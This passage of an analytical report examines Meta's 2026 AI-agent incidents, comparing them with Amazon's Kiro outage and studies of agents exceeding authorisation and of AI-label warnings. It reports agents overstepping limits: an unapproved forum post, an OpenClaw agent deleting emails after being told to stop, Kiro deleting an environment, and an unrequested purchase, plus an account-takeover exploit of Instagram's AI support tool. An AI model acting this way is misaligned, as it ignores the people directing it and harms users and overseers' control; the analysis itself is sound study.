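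Three months later, Clayton also had to comment on the lapse that exposed data from the Model Capability Initiative, a staff-tracking programme Meta had launched for US employees in April. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice to staff on 22 June listed 45,000 "hive tables" (tables in Hive, Meta's data warehouse). They contained conversations, performance data, and employees' prompts and transcriptions.

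Clayton told WIRED that Meta had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by employees. This statement is better than the one in March because it addresses access directly, covers all the data, and is worded as a finding from an unfinished investigation. It would also be easier to disprove, since a single log entry showing an employee browsing a colleague's conversations would contradict it. Its weakness is the word "improperly", which is nearly as vague as "mishandled". An employee who came across the data in an ordinary search may have read it without doing anything Meta would call improper.

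Meta's managers also gave more detail than they had in March, mostly to their own staff. According to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026), vice president Stephane Kasriel said the company discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold. Chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth told employees that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review and that Meta would share the findings. The programme was still suspended in September, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

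Bosworth later said in an interview that a researcher had put the data in the wrong place internally and that "there was no breach here". The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'* took this to mean that no outsider had broken in. Bosworth may well be right in that sense, but the Irish regulator's definition of a breach does not require an intruder. The GDPR could be relevant even though the programme tracked only US staff, because the tool could capture messages they received from colleagues abroad.

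Meta rated the June exposure SEV2, one level below the March incident on a scale that runs up to SEV0, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta considered the two-hour March exposure more severe than one that opened 45,000 tables to its entire workforce, most likely because the March incident involved users' data and the June one mainly involved employees'. If so, Meta's staff took the danger to users in March more seriously than the company's brief public statement suggests.

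TechSpot also quotes an employee who saw no evidence of malicious access but was "incensed" that Meta had not locked the data down as promised. That reaction is reasonable for the March incident too, because even if nobody misused the data, Meta had failed to keep it from people who were not supposed to see it.

### The Instagram support tool

Meta gave far more detail about the Instagram account takeovers when it reported them that June. The attackers exploited High Touch Support, an AI assistant that helped people who had lost access to their accounts. Users could ask it to email a password reset link. Because of a bug, the system did not check that the email address belonged to the account, so attackers could give their own address, receive the link and choose a new password. They could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof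 of identity such as a code. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked the method to takeovers of prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and wrote to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. That letter, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), lists the kinds of data that attackers could have seen, including direct messages. In it, Meta said it had switched off the tool, cancelled the reset links and forced the affected users to log in again through verified channels. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to look for similar faults in its other products.

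Meta also filed a notice in Maine, listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to the notice, the breach occurred on 17 April, six weeks before its discovery, and affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta dated its notice to users 19 June.

Meta calls the figure of 20,225 accounts an upper bound. It covers accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and which an unauthorised person had probably entered, but some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) mentions this but also says, incorrectly, that "at least" 20,225 accounts were compromised. Meta added that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen.

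In the letter, Meta also says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug "in a separate code path". This is a fair description if the check was missing from ordinary software and the AI model only passed on requests. It also points engineers to the right repair. But the tool was meant to return accounts to their owners, and the system it belonged to gave them to strangers. Meta's claim is true only if "the tool" excludes the check needed to make it safe.

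Clayton's remark in March that the agent had only provided a response is similar. In both cases Meta separated the AI component from the failure around it, and may have been technically correct. But someone whose account or data is at stake needs the whole system to be safe.

### Why only the outside attack produced a count of people

The law is probably the main reason. A company that has to file a breach notice in Maine must give the number of people affected, the date of the breach and the date it was discovered. State laws focus on acquisition of data and exempt good-faith access by employees, so an internal exposure often requires no filing. Maine's form also has a field for the date of any other breach notification in the previous 12 months, which Meta left blank. That is consistent with Meta having filed nothing in Maine about the March incident, but it doesn't confirm it.

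The Instagram attacks were also easier to count because each left a trail on a single account: a request with an unfamiliar email address, a new password, then a login. An employee's query comes from a legitimate work account and produces one log entry whether it returns one person's record or a million. Someone locked out of Instagram also notices and may complain in public, but a user whose record a Meta engineer has opened has no way of finding out.

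Still, Meta could have counted the users whose records were in the exposed systems without knowing whether anyone had opened them, so the difficulty of counting does not explain why it gave no figures for March. In June, its security notice stated the number of exposed tables within four days of the discovery, though the public learned that number only because WIRED saw the notice. A comparable figure for March may exist in the internal incident report. If Meta notified the Irish regulator, the regulator should have one too, because Article 33 requires companies to give the approximate number of people and records affected where possible.

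## The argument that a human could have made the same error

Meta's other main defence, besides its statement about user data, is about the cause of the March incident. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that a human could also have posted the inaccurate advice. This is a fair point about the advice, but it doesn't address the agent's other error, posting without approval, or how often agents make either error compared with people.

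### The argument step by step

Clayton made the argument only in passing. Spelled out as fully as possible, it runs:

1. The agent wrote a reply. It did not change any permissions, code or data.
2. Employees posted wrong technical advice on forums long before AI agents existed, and colleagues sometimes followed it.
3. The step that exposed the data was an engineer's, not the agent's.
4. If a colleague had posted the same advice and the engineer had followed it, the same exposure would have resulted.
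5. Therefore the incident reveals no danger peculiar to AI agents.

The first and third premises rest on Meta's word, but they fit what The Information reported. The second hardly needs evidence. The fourth is plausible because a command has the same effect whoever suggested it, although an engineer might not trust a bot and a colleague equally.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which establish only that a human could have made the same error. A human might not have posted the advice at all, and people may give such advice less often than agents do. If agents cause this kind of incident much more often than people do, they are a danger worth treating separately, even if a person could have caused any particular incident.

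### Wrong advice and the unapproved post

Only the first of the agent's two errors, its wrong advice, has an obvious human equivalent. People misremember commands, describe systems that have since changed, and answer questions they have misunderstood. But Clayton's claim is hard to check while the advice remains unpublished, because language models sometimes invent plausible settings or commands that do not exist, which a competent engineer would be unlikely to do.

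The agent's second error was posting its answer without the approval of the engineer who had asked for it. A colleague who answers a question on a staff forum needs nobody's approval, so the same act would normally not be an error. A closer comparison is an assistant whose manager asks for an analysis of someone else's question, and who publishes it before the manager has read it. This happens in offices, but it is a different failing from being wrong about a technical matter, and Clayton's comparison does not mention it.

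The two errors also made each other worse. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the colleague would never have seen it, and the engineer might have noticed the mistake or ignored the answer. If the advice had been correct, the unapproved post would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Whether the agent "took no action"

Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". This makes sense as an answer to the suspicion that the agent itself had changed permissions or copied data. Some later coverage made similar claims, and Meta had good reason to deny them.

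However, the sentence is misleading as a general description. The agent used a tool to post where other people could see the result, and this disputed action falls under the exception after "aside from."

Researchers who study agents would count such a post as an action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, illustrate their test of agents with a case much like Meta's. A user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but has not authorised it to post there through the user's account. The agent publishes a reply containing sensitive code, then gives the user the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues count the task as completed but the reply as unauthorised, whether or not it harms anyone. By the same standard, the agent at Meta would have overstepped even if its advice had been correct.

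### "Rogue agent" or operational failure

The Information used "rogue" in its headline and first sentence, and many outlets repeated it. Engadget's headline used the plainer "acting without permission". INCIBE complained that social media and some websites had sensationalised the incident as an AI "rebellion", when more careful reports had described an operational failure from the start.

In the weaker sense of "rogue", an agent does something outside its authority, as a rogue trader makes trades that the bank has not allowed. In the stronger sense, it pursues an aim of its own against the wishes of the people in charge. The public information about the March incident supports only the weaker sense. An agent that posts a helpful but mistaken answer in a thread where someone asked for help is most likely overstepping to finish the task.

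INCIBE is therefore right to reject talk of rebellion. But in its account, an engineer consults the agent on the forum and receives wrong instructions. That leaves out the unapproved post, the one fact that made "rogue" a reasonable word. An agent that exceeds its authority because its software lacked an approval step is both rogue in the weaker sense and an operational failure. "Acting without permission" is the better description because it doesn't suggest a motive.

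### Three objections to the comparison

The Verge immediately objected that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. Meta could reply that a human might not have, since people often answer colleagues from memory, and that a sensible reader checks a risky instruction whoever wrote it. That is a good reply to a general claim that people are careful, but it is weaker in this case because a particular person was in a position to test the advice. The engineer who ran the agent had asked for an analysis and could have tested or discarded it, but the agent posted it before the engineer had the chance.

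Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, argued that staff carry context that an agent lacks. An engineer may remember that an access group also covers customer records, even though no document mentions it. Meta's best answer is that the engineer who followed the advice was also on staff and presumably had at least some of this context, yet went ahead. A new employee would also lack this context, and an agent that can search internal files may find written warnings that everyone else has forgotten. Still, O'Reilly's point is a reason to expect an agent's wrong answers to be more dangerous on average than a colleague's, because a person who knows which systems are delicate will tend to hesitate before giving advice about them. Whether that difference mattered in March depends on what the advice was.

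At least on the published facts, Meta has a stronger argument than the consultant Tarek Nseir, who objected that no company would give an intern such access. As Nik Kairinos pointed out, the agent needed no privileged access, and interns can usually post on a staff forum. Nseir's objection would apply if the agent had broad permissions and used them, but Meta denies that it did so, and no reporter with access to the internal documents has contradicted this. The comparison with an intern is more useful as a case for review, because a manager who asks a new intern to draft an answer for a colleague will usually want to read it before it is sent.

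### Why "could" says nothing about frequency

Suppose that employees at some company post 200 technical answers a week on an internal forum, and that 2% of the answers are wrong. Readers follow 30% of the wrong answers without checking them, and 1% of those cases expose data. All these numbers are invented. The expected number of incidents per week is the product of the four:

200 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.012

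Now suppose that agents post 2,000 answers a week and are exactly as reliable as the employees, with readers who are exactly as careful.

| | 200 human answers | 2,000 agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per week | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers followed unchecked | 1.2 | 12 |
| Data exposures per week | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Average time between exposures | 83 weeks | 8 weeks |

The risk per answer is the same in both columns, about six in 100,000. After every incident, a spokesperson could truthfully say that a human could have made the same error. But the company would go from about one exposure every 19 months to one every two months. To return to the old frequency at the new volume, it would have to cut the risk per answer by 90%, for example by reducing the share of wrong answers from 2% to 0.2%.

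The example is a little unfair to agents. Without them, some of the 2,000 questions would have gone unanswered, and some of the people who asked would have guessed and caused an exposure themselves. The additional answers would save a lot of work, and a company might reasonably accept more incidents for that. But that is an argument about whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and it needs figures that Meta has not released, such as how many answers its agents post and how many are wrong.

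If the engineers who run the agents had to approve every draft and stopped half of the wrong ones, the 0.12 would fall to 0.06. The March agent's second error therefore affects how often its first error causes harm.

### How often models answer when they do not know

The equal error rates in the example are an assumption. One reason to doubt it is that language models often give a wrong answer instead of none. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this tendency. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly to which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) presented the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six subject areas, including software engineering.

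Rates differ widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's models were much worse earlier in the year. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

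These figures are percentages of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about five questions in every hundred. At the same accuracy, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers in every hundred. Greater knowledge does not stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it missed.

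The test cannot show how likely Meta's agent was to be wrong in March. Nobody outside Meta knows which model the agent used, all the models above except perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol are newer, and an agent that can look things up in internal documents does not depend on memory alone. The test also has no human comparison group. People bluff too, but on a forum with many readers, those who don't know the answer can leave the question to someone else, so most of those who reply think they know. An agent told to analyse a question can't leave it to someone else, and if it finds no answer and doesn't say so, its user will get a guess.

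### How often agents exceed their instructions

Several studies from 2026 are relevant to the unapproved post. Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 286 tasks, with three kinds of agent software and two settings for how long the model reasons. For each task, they specified in advance what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorised. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made practically no difference.

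Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built each task around some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and everyday tasks often contain no such pressure. They also started from 44 documented cases, so the resemblance between their forum example and the Meta incident may not be a coincidence. But the result does show that an agent can overstep without malicious input. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for planted malicious instructions.

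Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is only a correlation. The study's simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy engineer might approve a post without reading it.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a much larger effect from the surrounding software. They gave programming agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held some rubbish and the only backup of a set of passwords, and recorded whether the agents did more than the user had asked. Across about 7,500 runs, agents in three products that let them proceed freely exceeded the request 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the model. In a fourth product, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so 0.2% to 4.5% of the time. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,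 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, and it did not do much better than the other two kinds of software in their study. Their tasks were different, and an agent that pauses before a risky file command may not pause before sending a message. So a product's reputation for caution is a poor guide to whether it will ask before posting on a forum. Developers have to test that action, or block it until a person approves.

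Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, never overstepped in a set of paired tasks when the prompt spelled out what the user had consented to. When they removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks. If the engineer at Meta asked for an analysis without telling the agent not to post it, this result would make the unapproved post less surprising.

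Records of real incidents show the same pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases and found that in 261 of them the system had gone beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Meta's agent similarly made a post when it had been asked for analysis. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts reflect what people reported, not how often agents fail in use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counted 276 instances in which an agent took a consequential step without asking, and 81 in which it asked needlessly. Users may be less likely to report an unnecessary question, but only a strong bias would account for the whole difference.

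The newest models may still have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at working out what its user wants and that "mission creep" is common, though this is one commentator's impression.

None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, so they don't prove that agents exceed their instructions more often than employees do. It is hard to believe that office workers would do so in a fifth of tasks, even awkward ones, but nobody seems to have checked. Meta's internal post from April, about disruptive actions that a person would probably not take, is some evidence against the comparison with employees.

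### Summer Yue's lost instruction

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the email of Summer Yue, a Meta alignment director, even though she had instructed it to ask first. Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well, before using it on her real one. In a message that Willison quotes on his weblog, she wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

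Screenshots show that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm to describe what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. They also show that the agent carried on, and that one of its notes on its own commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It deleted hundreds of emails before Yue physically intervened, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

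Compaction could have removed the original instruction, but it doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. The software may not have passed those messages to the model until a long-running command had finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but she told a user on X that she might have missed something.

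A human assistant could also have forgotten the rule about asking, but would almost certainly have stopped at the first "Do not do that". It would also be odd for a person to remember the task in detail and forget the one condition attached to it, whereas software that condenses a text can easily drop a short sentence and keep the rest. Among the pressures in their tests, Zhang and colleagues list a large but ordinary collection of material that pushes an early limit out of view.

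The same thing could have happened in March if the only barrier to posting was a sentence in the agent's instructions. That is less likely than in Yue's case, because one forum question is much shorter than an inbox, though the agent may have read many internal files to answer it. An approval button would have worked in either case, because compaction affects only the text that the model receives.

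### Amazon's Kiro outage

A month before the Meta incident, Amazon had used nearly the same argument. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division. The main one, in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI programming agent, to make changes to a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

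Amazon told the Financial Times that the 13-hour AWS outage was "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

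The rebuttal is correct that anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment. It does not address how likely an engineer would have been to choose that remedy for an ordinary fault. Nor does calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" settle much, because the permissions determined how much damage the agent's choice could do, and the agent still made the choice. Frequency matters here too. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. <br>

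Amazon's comparison between agent and human is weaker than Meta's in one respect, because Kiro carried out the destructive step itself, whereas at Meta an engineer did. Nseir's objection about access applies well to Kiro, though it largely doesn't apply to Meta's agent. But Amazon's account is much more useful to outsiders because it names the service, the kind of fault and at least one remedy, none of which Meta's account gives.

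Amazon's remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a second person to approve changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues write that production changes already required two-person sign-off and that Kiro bypassed it by inheriting an engineer's elevated permissions. If so, Amazon probably closed a gap in an existing rule. The new safeguard is compatible with Amazon's claim of user error, since it would also stop a careless engineer, but it would be just as sensible if the agent was at fault. A company can therefore maintain that a human could have made the same error and still add a check that catches both human and agent errors. If a single engineer at Meta could open the data to colleagues without anyone else's approval, a similar rule might have prevented the March exposure, whether a person or an agent had written the advice.

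## Whether labelling the advice as AI-written shifts the fault to the engineer

Meta's final defence is that the advice was labelled as automated, so the engineer should have checked it before following it. The label gave the engineer a reason to check, but most experiments suggest such labels change people's behaviour only a little, and the checks most likely to have prevented the exposure are ones a company has to build.

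### How Meta gets from the footer to the fault

Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. A footer identified the reply as automated.
2. The employee's own reply in the thread showed awareness of this.
3. AI systems make mistakes, so anyone who knowingly takes advice from one should check it.
4. A check would have revealed the error before it did any harm.
5. The fault therefore lies mainly with the engineer who didn't check.

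In speaking to The Verge, Clayton left the duty to check and the conclusion about fault unstated.

The evidence that the employee knew the advice was AI-written is fairly good. People overlook footers, but someone who addresses a bot as a bot in a reply has clearly noticed. Meta hasn't published the footer or the reply, though, and the engineer's degree of fault depends on the footer's wording. An engineer who ignored an instruction such as "Test this before you apply it to a live system" would be much more at fault than one who saw only "Automated reply", which identifies the writer.

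Meta's agent posted its answer without approval, and even a reader who knew that a bot had written it may not have known this. When a colleague asks an agent a question and the answer appears in the thread, it is natural to assume that the colleague read it and thought it worth posting.

Clayton's phrase "had the engineer that acted on that known better" is also odd. People ask technical questions because they don't know the answer. If the engineer who acted on the advice had also asked the question, as several outlets report, Clayton was partly saying that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had not needed help.

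### Knowing that a machine wrote it and knowing that it is wrong

When every automated reply carries the same label, readers learn that the source is sometimes wrong, but not which replies are wrong. If a bot is right 95 times in 100, a reader who checks every answer will find nothing wrong in 95 of them, and most people who have that experience will start to check less.

Meta could reply that the stakes were high and that nobody should change access to user data on unverified advice. This is a better argument than the one about the footer, but it bases the duty to check on the danger of the change. The engineer would have had the same duty if a colleague had written the advice, so the label adds little to the engineer's fault.

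The label argument is also hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that a human could have made the same error. The footer is a reason for extra caution only if a bot's advice is less reliable than a colleague's. Meta can therefore hold both positions only by conceding that agents make such errors more often than people do, which would mean it had put a riskier adviser on a forum where staff go for help.

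*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisers such as customer service chatbots and employers' knowledge tools. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. A footer can at most make readers sceptical, but Clayton's argument requires it to lead them to check the answer and find the mistake.

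### Experiments with labels and general warnings

People can believe that a message is AI-written and be no harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by a language model, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. On average the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

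This is evidence against assuming that people who know advice is AI-written will treat it with caution, but the study's setting differed greatly from an engineering forum. The participants risked nothing by agreeing, the label called the AI an expert, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so sceptical readers had none to catch.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a result more favourable to Meta. The study gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and two pictures of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered, saw advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, participants resisted wrong advice that contradicted their own answer 44% of the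 time without the reminder and 56% of the time with it (p = .05). Those who saw the reminder were no less willing to accept good advice. The gains on the estimation task were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

So a fixed warning can help, and adding one takes almost no effort. But people who had just read the reminder still followed wrong advice in 44% of cases, even though the conditions were favourable in two ways. Every participant had already worked out an answer to compare with the advice, which an engineer asking for help may not have, and they saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade in long-term use, as people learn to ignore a message that is always there. Employees who read automated replies every week would have had time to learn to ignore it. However, an engineer can look things up, which the participants were not allowed to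 do.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students, tested a warning much like those on commercial chatbots. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how the students used the advice. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who changed diagnosis was not necessarily wrong, and the trial measured deference more than failure to catch errors.

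Blanchard and colleagues found that, across the studies they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. They also note that direct studies of advisers provided by organisations are rare, so nobody has properly tested a footer on an employer's own tool.

### Programmers reviewing AI-labelled code

The experiment whose participants most closely match Meta's workforce was run at Microsoft in October and November 2025. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. A randomly assigned line in the accompanying message stated whether the author had used AI. It had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments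 they left. Almost all the reviewers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves.

The label at Microsoft described a human author who had used AI as an aid, whereas the footer in Meta's March incident marked the reply as a bot's. Some reviewers at Microsoft may also have missed the label, although at least some noticed it, since 28 of 238 written remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The number of comments is only a rough measure of how careful reviewers were, because it doesn't show whether they found the bugs.

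Labels seem to matter more to people who are less used to AI. Butler and colleagues cite a study of a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. They also cite an older experiment in which engineers rejected code labelled as machine-made more often than code labelled as human-written. These findings give Meta some support, but its staff in 2026 were probably much more like Microsoft's reviewers.

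A label can also make people distrust advice without checking it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. They then told participants that a person had written one fix and AI the other, when AI had written both. Most ignored the information, but some dropped the fix they had chosen once they heard that AI had written it. Those who switched relied on the supposed author instead of the code. An engineer with only one answer on a forum has no other fix to switch to, and would have to test it or wait.

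*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them spend about five extra seconds on a short passage that normally took 15, and up to 60% more time on complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they did not read it more closely. The study did not measure whether they found more faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The participants were also there to review code, whereas someone who reads a forum to solve a problem will probably give an answer less attention.

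Even people looking for errors often miss them. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at a given point. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both judgements. They didn't need a warning to check the code, because judging it was their task. If the advice at Meta was subtly wrong, the engineer could have read it carefully and still followed it.

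Careful reading does appear to help. In a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that those who read AI-written code more carefully less often reported accepting code that later turned out to have a bug (a correlation of −0.53). This supports Clayton's view that a more careful engineer might have avoided the incident, although the finding rests on self-reported habits. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code.

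The most common check in the survey was running the code and looking at the output, which 73.3% did. Only 26.7% used unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts), and 20.7% asked a colleague to review the code. Running code to check it is sensible on a private machine, but at Meta that step could itself have exposed the data. The output might also have looked fine, because loosening a permission can get something working without any sign that hundreds of other people can now open the same table.

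### Training, experience and better warnings

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs, comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

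The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They knew the advice came from a language model, had learned that such models make mistakes, and were free to ignore it. A footer labelling advice as AI-written gives readers less preparation than this. But every participant had the training, so the trial does not show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

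Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Meta could fairly expect a senior engineer to be harder to mislead than a new one. But it has not said how experienced this engineer was, and even the very experienced radiologists gave more wrong ratings than right ones when the suggestion was wrong.

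A doctor in the medical settings has the patient's details on the page and years of training in that kind of judgement, while an engineer who asks a question on Meta's forum lacks some relevant knowledge. But the engineer can often test a change somewhere safe first, which a doctor with a written case cannot do.

Warnings work better when they point to a particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that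 of the accuracy figure. In studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, telling people where an AI system tends to fail also helped them catch its errors.

Meta could have used similar warnings on its forum. Its software could have sent each answer to another model to check, or marked any reply that recommended changing permissions. If the March footer did something like this, Clayton's argument is much stronger, but "a disclaimer noted in the footer" sounds more like a standard line of text.

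### Pressure to use AI at Meta

Labelling advice as AI-written is also a weaker warning when the company urges its staff to use AI. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that, from 2026, Meta would include the results employees achieved with AI among its expectations in performance reviews. The report came about four months before the incident, so the policy could have influenced the people involved.

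Such a policy would matter particularly at Meta. Gergely describes the company's reviews as much harsher than those at Google or Apple. Managers have quotas for each rating and compete to get their own staff into the higher ones. Engineers learn over a few years to keep all their metrics above their colleagues', so they have good reason to be seen using AI.

The pressure to use AI probably applies more to the engineer who ran the agent than to the one who followed its advice. The employee with the question had asked colleagues on a forum, and someone else brought in the agent. There is no evidence that either acted to please a manager. Encouraging employees to use AI does not mean encouraging them to skip checks, though it does make AI-written answers so common that a footer labelling them stops standing out.

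The best-known examples of pressure at Meta came too late to explain the incident. On 20 April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta planned to lay off 10% of its staff. Gergely writes that when Meta confirmed the plan, engineers also learned that managers would look at their token counts in performance reviews. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, so the count measures how much someone uses AI.) Some engineers then ran AI tools just to raise their counts.

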